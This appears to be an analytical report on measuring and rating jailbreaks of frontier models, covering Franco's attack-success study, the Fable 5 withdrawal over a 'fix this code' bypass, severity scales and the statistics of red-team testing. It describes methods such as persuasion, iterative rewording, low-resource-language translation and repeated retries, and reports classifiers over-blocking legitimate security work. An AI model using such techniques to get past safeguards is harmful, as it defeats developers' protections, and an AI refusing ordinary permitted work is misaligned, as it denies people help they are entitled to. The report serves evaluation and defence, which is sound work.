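A developer may have to repeat all this work when it replaces the model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The requests covered ten categories of harm. An AI attacker disguised or reworded them using four families of attack:

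- Tree search writes many candidate prompts and develops the most promising.
- Iterative rewriting revises a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion gives the request a convincing justification in a single attempt.
- Static disguise applies a fixed change, such as a code or a standard role-play.

An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

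Static disguise succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each, which suggests that defences against well-known tricks can hold up. Iterative rewriting succeeded in 7.7% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, but Franco completed only part of those runs. Franco tested Fable 5.1 only with tree search and persuasion, so a fair comparison of all three models has to use those two methods.

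| Category of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy and data | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Content and culture | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
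| Advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, mainly because of persuasion, which succeeded in 597 of 7,826 attempts against it and 33 of 7,826 against Fable 5. Tree search succeeded 8.8% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.0% against Fable 5, and much of this smaller gap arose because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Among attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded 12.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5. The gap for persuasion remained large among these attempts, at 9.5% for Fable 5.1 and 0.7% for Fable 5.

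A model's resistance in one area is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another. Fable 5.1 kept most of its predecessor's resistance in cybersecurity but became less resistant in fraud and manipulation. In child safety, successful tree searches fell from 76 to 41, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successful persuasion attacks rose from 1 to 34, so the total barely changed, from 77 to 75. If Anthropic did repair this weakness between versions, the repair worked against tree search but not against persuasion.

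Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with it, which seriously weakens the comparison. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by similar proportions. But it may have helped persuasion more than tree search, because persuasion depends on one well-written prompt, while tree search can make up for poor writing by trying again. The study also did not reproduce the filters and monitoring of the finished products, and none of its 55 subcategories is devoted to biological or chemical weapons. It is better evidence that resistance can decline between versions than of how much catastrophic misuse either model would allow.

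### What "none found" means

Red teams stop when their time or money runs out, so whether they find a universal jailbreak depends on their effort as well as the system's safety. A reader who doesn't know how much effort they made cannot interpret a report that they found none. Even a detailed statistical analysis of their attempts cannot cover attacks they had no time to invent.

Instead, AISI often reports how long a successful attack took. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that Davies's team at AISI broke one model in about ten minutes and another, released six months later, in more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the first attack was quick because the team used a public jailbreak it already knew, so the ratio partly reflects how much of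 each attack the team had to invent. Davies called time a rough measure and said the team had still broken every model it tested.

The same model can also look strong or weak depending on the subject tested. In one case Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to the developer's investment in biology. The time measured for biological requests therefore can't be used to predict how long the safeguards against other harms would hold.

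*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A dollar figure is more useful than "none found" because readers can compare it with what a criminal group or a government could afford. The result doesn't contradict AISI's results on GPT-5.6, since AISI had inside access and OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI published.

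What counts as a successful attack matters as much as the effort testers put in. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same week, researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, bypassed the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Getting some information about biological weapons from a chatbot is much easier than finding one technique that reliably gets help with a whole project.

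Total hours can also exaggerate how thoroughly a system was tested. In Franco's study, successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two steps, so a hundred hours with one method may reveal little more than ten. When a developer changes the system during a test, the hours before the last change were spent attacking an earlier version. A red team that finds nothing should therefore state how long it attacked the final version, what access it had and which methods it tried.

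## The Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and the rating of bypasses by severity

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it three days later and brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier. The US government considered the bypass that led to the withdrawal serious enough to justify export controls, while an outside expert who read the report on it said it wasn't a bypass. This dispute over severity, which a block rate doesn't measure, prompted Anthropic to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks.

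### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic considers the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. The first results looked good. SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks for particular tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic's automated attackers, which could back up and try another approach when a safeguard stopped them, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most tasks in that test were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

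*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model to report that government testers at AISI got further. They developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

Researchers at Amazon wrote the report that led to the withdrawal. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed it at Anthropic's request and describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with deliberate ones. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it, which required finding the flaws. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the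 repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Kahn reports in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

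Accounts of the government's reasons differ. CNAS says officials had heard of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames a different jailbreak, which a well-known hobbyist had published online. Anthropic, Moussouris and Kahn all point to the Amazon report, so Hall is probably wrong about the cause. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026), so other agencies did not formally check Commerce's judgment of how serious the bypass was.

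The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier was one of the conditions. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

### Whether the report showed a real bypass

Moussouris argued that the Amazon researchers had asked for and received ordinary defensive help. People who protect software need an AI model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests to confirm that they work. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she called it "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen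 her as a reviewer, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 gave attackers no unique advantage, because other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. Moussouris, who also signed, said the other signatories had not read the report. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon had found, though it is a good record of what security professionals thought other models could do.

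Anthropic's officials made a similar argument in private. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), they told the administration that the technique was simple, that other models could produce the same results and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The administration called it a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". The main concern, which Kahn raises, is that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's software.

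Anthropic's own rules appear to permit most of the behaviour, but not all of it. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It counts repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. It classes developing exploits as high-risk, which Fable 5 should refuse, but the Amazon researchers obtained one exploit demonstration. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws. It first mentioned the exploit demonstration in its June 30 post.

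The two sides may have been describing the same code. A script that tests whether a repair works often has to trigger the original flaw, so one expert may call it a test and another an exploit. The technique did get past a safeguard in a narrow sense, since Fable 5 did much of what it had refused to do once the request was described differently. How much that mattered depends on what else someone could have obtained with the technique.

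### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The redeployment post doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much they varied. The attempts may have repeated Amazon's prompts, reworded them, or applied the same technique to other code, each a harder test than the one before. An attacker who can retry also has more than one chance to get past the classifier.

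The post gives no block rate for any other technique. It reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support for the system as a whole, but it covers both versions, so it doesn't show that the new one generalises better. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in its own account.

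Two results on other techniques predate the fix, so they don't measure what the new classifier added. Hall's employer, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for AI systems and tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model. It found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum, but the fall is large enough to suggest real progress. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that attacks seeking exploits or ransomware almost never succeeded against Fable 5.

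The published evidence shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem in a system that was already hard to attack, but not whether the fix improved protection against anything else. Anthropic could have measured this by running the eleven catalogue jailbreaks, the two from the bug bounty, and its own automated attacks against the old and new classifiers, but its post reports no such comparison.

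As Moussouris had predicted, the new classifier also flags more harmless coding work, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more. Some increase was hard to avoid, because the Amazon researchers had worded their request as a programmer would. A classifier that generalises better to new versions of such an attack is likely to block more honest programmers too.

### The safety margin

Anthropic uses a safety margin to guard against jailbreaks it hasn't seen yet. If all requests about computer security were arranged in a line from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, a developer with a perfect classifier would put the boundary just before the first dangerous request. Anthropic puts it closer to the harmless end, and closer for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The requests between those two points are the margin, and they include much of the low-risk security work on Anthropic's list, such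 as scanning public systems, and some requests that the company considers entirely benign.

In the mustard example, a developer worried only about mustard might still use a classifier that blocks recipes for every condiment. Someone who tricked the model into giving a ketchup recipe would have bypassed the classifier without learning anything dangerous.

The margin can protect against an unfamiliar technique because the classifier doesn't have to recognise it. Many jailbreaks make a request look more innocent than it is. With a wide margin, a dangerous request has to look much more innocent to get through, so a trick that changes the classifier's output only slightly obtains only harmless material. The margin helps less when an attack conceals the subject altogether. If the classifier cannot decode a cipher, or receives only one ordinary-looking piece of a larger task, the request may get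 through despite a wide margin.

The safety margin also interrupts some honest users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions interrupted by mistake must be lower. But the interruptions mostly affect people whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. The Resilient Cyber article reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 when asked for recent research on jailbreaks. According to the open letter, the protections were so aggressive that security professionals were joking about them on launch day.

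### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic uses the margin to rate jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

On June 30 Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. It considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. This is reasonable for a cyberattack that requires many different steps, but less so where one answer could supply the only step an attacker was missing.

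The definition of "universal" also varies. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a universal jailbreak must reliably produce forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". CNAS requires only that the same added text work on many different requests. On June 12 Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it evidently did not count the jailbreak AISI had extended to agentic tasks. A count of universal jailbreaks may leave out one that lasts through a single long attack, which could be more useful to a criminal than one that works on a hundred separate questions.

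### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

These categories mainly describe how much a jailbreak unblocks. To decide how urgently to respond, a developer also needs to know how much the jailbreak helps an attacker and how soon somebody could use it. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with the partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

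| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models already give the same help, or only an expert could pick out the useful answers |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
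| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

The assessors add the scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a common database attack copied from tutorials gets CJS-0.

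Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which helps justify adding the scores. If each extra point stood for three times the harm, two extra points would stand for nine times, so adding points would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. This multiplication also explains the special rule for capability gain, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm, however many people know about it.

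The calculated level is provisional, and assessors can raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising it:

- One of the outputs is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

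This floor prevents a company from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but the company can still choose low scores to begin with. The most tempting score to set low is capability gain, because a zero there cancels all the others.

Discoverability has a weakness too. A technique that one trusted researcher found and kept secret scores zero, but somebody else may find it independently. The score can also rise suddenly if the technique leaks, so a developer that delays a repair because of a low score may not have it ready when the problem becomes urgent.

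### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three hypothetical cases, somebody jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. The jailbreak rates as more severe because it gives the attacker a new capability. In the other case, somebody uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today. The model's output is essentially the same as in the first two cases, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

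Scoring jailbreaks this way is reasonable because a model that refuses to find a flaw a free scanner would find doesn't hinder attackers, but does deprive defenders of a useful tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise notes that what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. Software flaws also become less dangerous over time, because defenders can install a fix once they know about them. The argument would be weaker for a pathogen that several models could help someone make, because nobody can patch the human body in the same way.

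By this standard, the Amazon technique would probably get CJS-0. In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The technique might have rated as more severe on the other three axes, since it required little skill, was not tied to a single flaw and soon became public, so its rating depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models.

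Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers obtained, and concluded that the technique had not exposed any capabilities unique to Mythos. But the researchers mostly used flaws that were already public or deliberately planted. If the technique had also worked on code with subtle, undiscovered flaws, Fable 5 might have found some that the weaker models could not. Jailbreaks, like fixes, can generalise beyond the cases they were tested on, so to justify a zero, an assessor should also try the technique on the hardest tasks the stronger model can do.

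The rule has a second problem when several developers use it. If two companies' models give the same dangerous help, each company can rate a jailbreak of its own model zero by pointing to the other's, even though attackers would lose that help if both companies fixed their safeguards. The least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone, especially if it releases a model's weights, which it can't take back. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models in Anthropic's comparison, and Moonshot's safeguards on other Kimi models have already failed.

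0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks almost the other way round, giving a technique a higher score when it works on more companies' models. On its scale of 0 to 10, 40% of the score depends on the share of vendors and models affected, so a jailbreak that works on all of them starts with four points. The rest depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are.

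The two scales are useful for different decisions. A government deciding whether to withdraw one model needs to know what attackers would lose, and Anthropic's comparison with other models helps to show this. The comparison is strong evidence that withdrawing Fable 5 because of the tasks in the Amazon report protected very little. A government estimating the danger from the whole industry should not subtract what other companies' models already allow.

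### Who sets the baseline

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and reported the results. The draft scale doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are developing it together, all sell access to AI models. The Resilient Cyber article compares this to software companies rating the flaws in their own products. Its writer would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the objection would be valid regardless.

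CNAS would give the job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and then judge their severity. This would have settled some of the factual questions about the Amazon report before anyone withdrew a model. CNAS also suggests four axes of its own:

- Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on.
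- Depth is whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether it is already available elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

CNAS's main addition is depth, which would have given some weight to AISI's work on Fable 5 whether or not anyone called the jailbreak universal. CNAS keeps the comparison with other available tools, so government assessors would still have to choose a baseline, but they wouldn't be judging their own product.

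The Resilient Cyber article also draws a warning from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although a base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is important. The article cites research finding that repairing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that includes such factors.

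The severity of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is deployed. A technique that may only cause embarrassment in a customer-service chatbot could be dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems. Anthropic's four axes cover the technique and what it unblocks, but not the deployment. A business using the model would still have to assess the risk in its own deployment, and most won't, according to the article.

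In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, this rules out known jailbreaks at CJS-4 but not at CJS-3. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin but produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Both can be true because the company defines false positives in that documentation as uses that the classifier is not meant to block. If this definition excludes harmless requests inside the margin, the margin can grow without raising the reported number of false positives.

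### Loosening the biology classifier

By contrast, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. On August 7, 2026, it announced a narrower version of the very broad classifier it had used at launch. In its testing, the update reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5.

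To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The company says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology. Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier missed such requests, before or after the update, and it reports no results from red teaming.

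An 85% drop in fallbacks could have two causes. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless biology from dangerous biology, which would not reduce safety. Or Anthropic may have moved the boundary closer to the dangerous requests, which would leave jailbreaks a smaller margin to cross. Anthropic's description suggests that it did both. Running the old and new classifiers on the same held-out attacks and publishing both block rates would separate the two effects. Anthropic did this with its weapons classifiers in 2025.

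Anthropic gave a block rate for Fable 5's cybersecurity fix but didn't say how much false positives increased. For the biology update, it gave the reduction in fallbacks but no block rate. The missing block rate for biology is the more serious gap. Anthropic could play down the Amazon report because weaker models produced the same results, but its own assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

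## What a passed test proves about the failure rate

Suppose a developer fixes its model, then tests it with 300 attacks that weren't used to build the fix, and none of them gets a harmful answer. The failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate, the share of all such attacks that would succeed, may be higher, because 300 attempts can easily miss a rare failure. The result still limits how high the true rate can be, though that limit is often looser than you would expect from 300 attacks.

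### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the true failure rate, and suppose the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The system withstands each attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5%, the chance of withstanding all 300 attempts would be about one in five million. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be about 74%, so passing the test would not rule out that rate.

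Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that remains, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, this gives 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper. It also calculates a bound of 0.57% for the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

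A bound with 95% confidence can still be wrong in up to 5% of tests. A fix that fails 1% of the time will pass all 300 attempts about one time in twenty, so a developer that tests twenty such fixes should expect about one of them to pass every attempt.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers had no success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. They used prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If the scenarios were independent, the formula allows a true failure rate as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers do not choose theirs at random.

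### Attacks that succeed or fail together

Now suppose that the 300 prompts are 30 techniques, each reworded ten times. If all ten wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have observed only 30 separate outcomes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this extreme case, in which each group of related questions counts as one observation. The bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Developers can easily have a language model write thousands of rewordings, so a test can grow very large without covering more techniques.

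Usually the wordings of a technique are related without being interchangeable. The standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each group. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between groups, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). If ρ is 0, knowing the technique doesn't help to predict the outcome, and if it is 1, the technique determines the outcome completely. For 300 prompts in groups of ten, the results are:

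| ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur warns that the middle rows of such a table are only rough, because the correction was designed for variances, not exact bounds. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups. For ρ = 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%, so the correction is too pessimistic in this case.

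The correlation can be very high in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Its ρ was about 0.9, so several thousand questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. The benchmark doesn't test safety, but its questions come from templates, and many jailbreak prompts are made the same way.

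Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test in which no prompt succeeds, because every outcome is the same. They could estimate it by running the prompts on the unrepaired system, where some succeed, although the fix may change how the outcomes are related. The cautious alternative is to assume that ρ is 1 and count techniques instead of prompts. A developer that wants a tighter bound should therefore test new techniques rather than more rewordings.

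### Harmful answers that the judge misses

Most large tests use an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge's accuracy by two rates, sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes.

If the judge's sensitivity is s, a test with no flagged answers bounds only the rate of failures the judge detects, which is p × s. Dividing that bound by s gives the bound on all failures. With 300 independent attempts, a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers raises the bound from 1% to about 1.2%, and one that catches half raises it to 2%. Missed answers can also compound the effect of reusing techniques. If the prompts are rewordings of 30 techniques and the judge tends to miss all the answers to a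 particular technique, a sensitivity of 80% raises the bound from 9.5% to about 12%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successful attacks automated judges miss. The researchers ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 missed three of the 48, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. At those miss rates, if a judge found no successes in 300 independent attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.1% with Llama Guard 3, 1.8% with the HarmBench classifier and 3.7% with OpenAI's tool. These figures are only a rough guide, because one of the researchers did all the labelling and the answers came from two small, older models.

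False alarms have the opposite effect, making a system look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance when the attacks and models varied. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

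Asking the same judge again helps little, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on the VerifyBench benchmark, ten ratings from one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Comparing the judge's ratings with people's on a sample of answers is a better check. If the test found no failures, the sample has to include harmful answers from elsewhere, such as the unrepaired model, because the test answers may contain none.

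### How the judging rule changes the result

Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator.

In the experiment, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model. Based on human labels, it was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 answers and disagreed on the other 112. For example, one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

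Such disagreements can change which model looks more vulnerable. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable by the human labels. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, while OpenAI's tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, partly because the tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the threshold. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% counting only scores of 5.

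Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge looked for specific and convincing help. Of 50 answers they examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

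Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harmful, choose an evaluator that fits that definition, and check the evaluator against human labels. They should also publish the evaluator's instructions, version and pass mark, and consider comparing models under more than one evaluator. For a fix aimed at catastrophic misuse, the definition of harmful should include any answer that would help an attacker, even if it is incomplete or carries a warning.

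### What retries add

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose a fix blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^K, which is about 63% for 100 attempts. But if the prompt alone determines the outcome, 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so sending the same prompt 100 times doesn't improve the attacker's chances. A test that tries each prompt once gives the same 99% block rate in both cases.

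To tell the cases apart, testers need each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it once. Real models fall between the extremes because they choose their words partly at random, while the prompt strongly affects the odds. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times each, with word choice set to be fairly random. Depending on the model, between 13% and 24% of requests got different decisions across the five attempts. Some of these differences were errors by the judge. In one model, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so the range may overstate how often decisions change for requests about weapons.

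Retries can expose failures that a single attempt misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and it refused all of them on the first attempt. They collected 100 answers to each request. Their strictest automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't carry over to current systems, but any model whose answers vary randomly between attempts can have the same problem.

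Retries also help attackers against a newer, better-defended model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent with equal chances, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%, so some cases evidently resisted far more attempts than the average rate would suggest.

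Testers can measure this directly by trying every request many times and reporting what share has been broken after one, ten and 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to predict that share for larger numbers of attempts. The method fits a distribution of success chances across all the requests, so that some can have chances too small to have appeared yet. A simpler forecast, based on each request's own success rate so far, would treat any request still unbroken after 100 attempts as if it could never be broken. When attempts increase from n to N, the paper's model multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by (n/N)^α, where α is estimated from the data.

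The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simple forecast was 63%, the method's forecast was 74% and the true figure was 75%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the method's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simple forecast. This is good evidence that the method can predict results for ten times as many attempts as were tested. However, each fitted curve applies only to one attack, model, judge and set of requests, and failures too rare to appear in testing require other methods.

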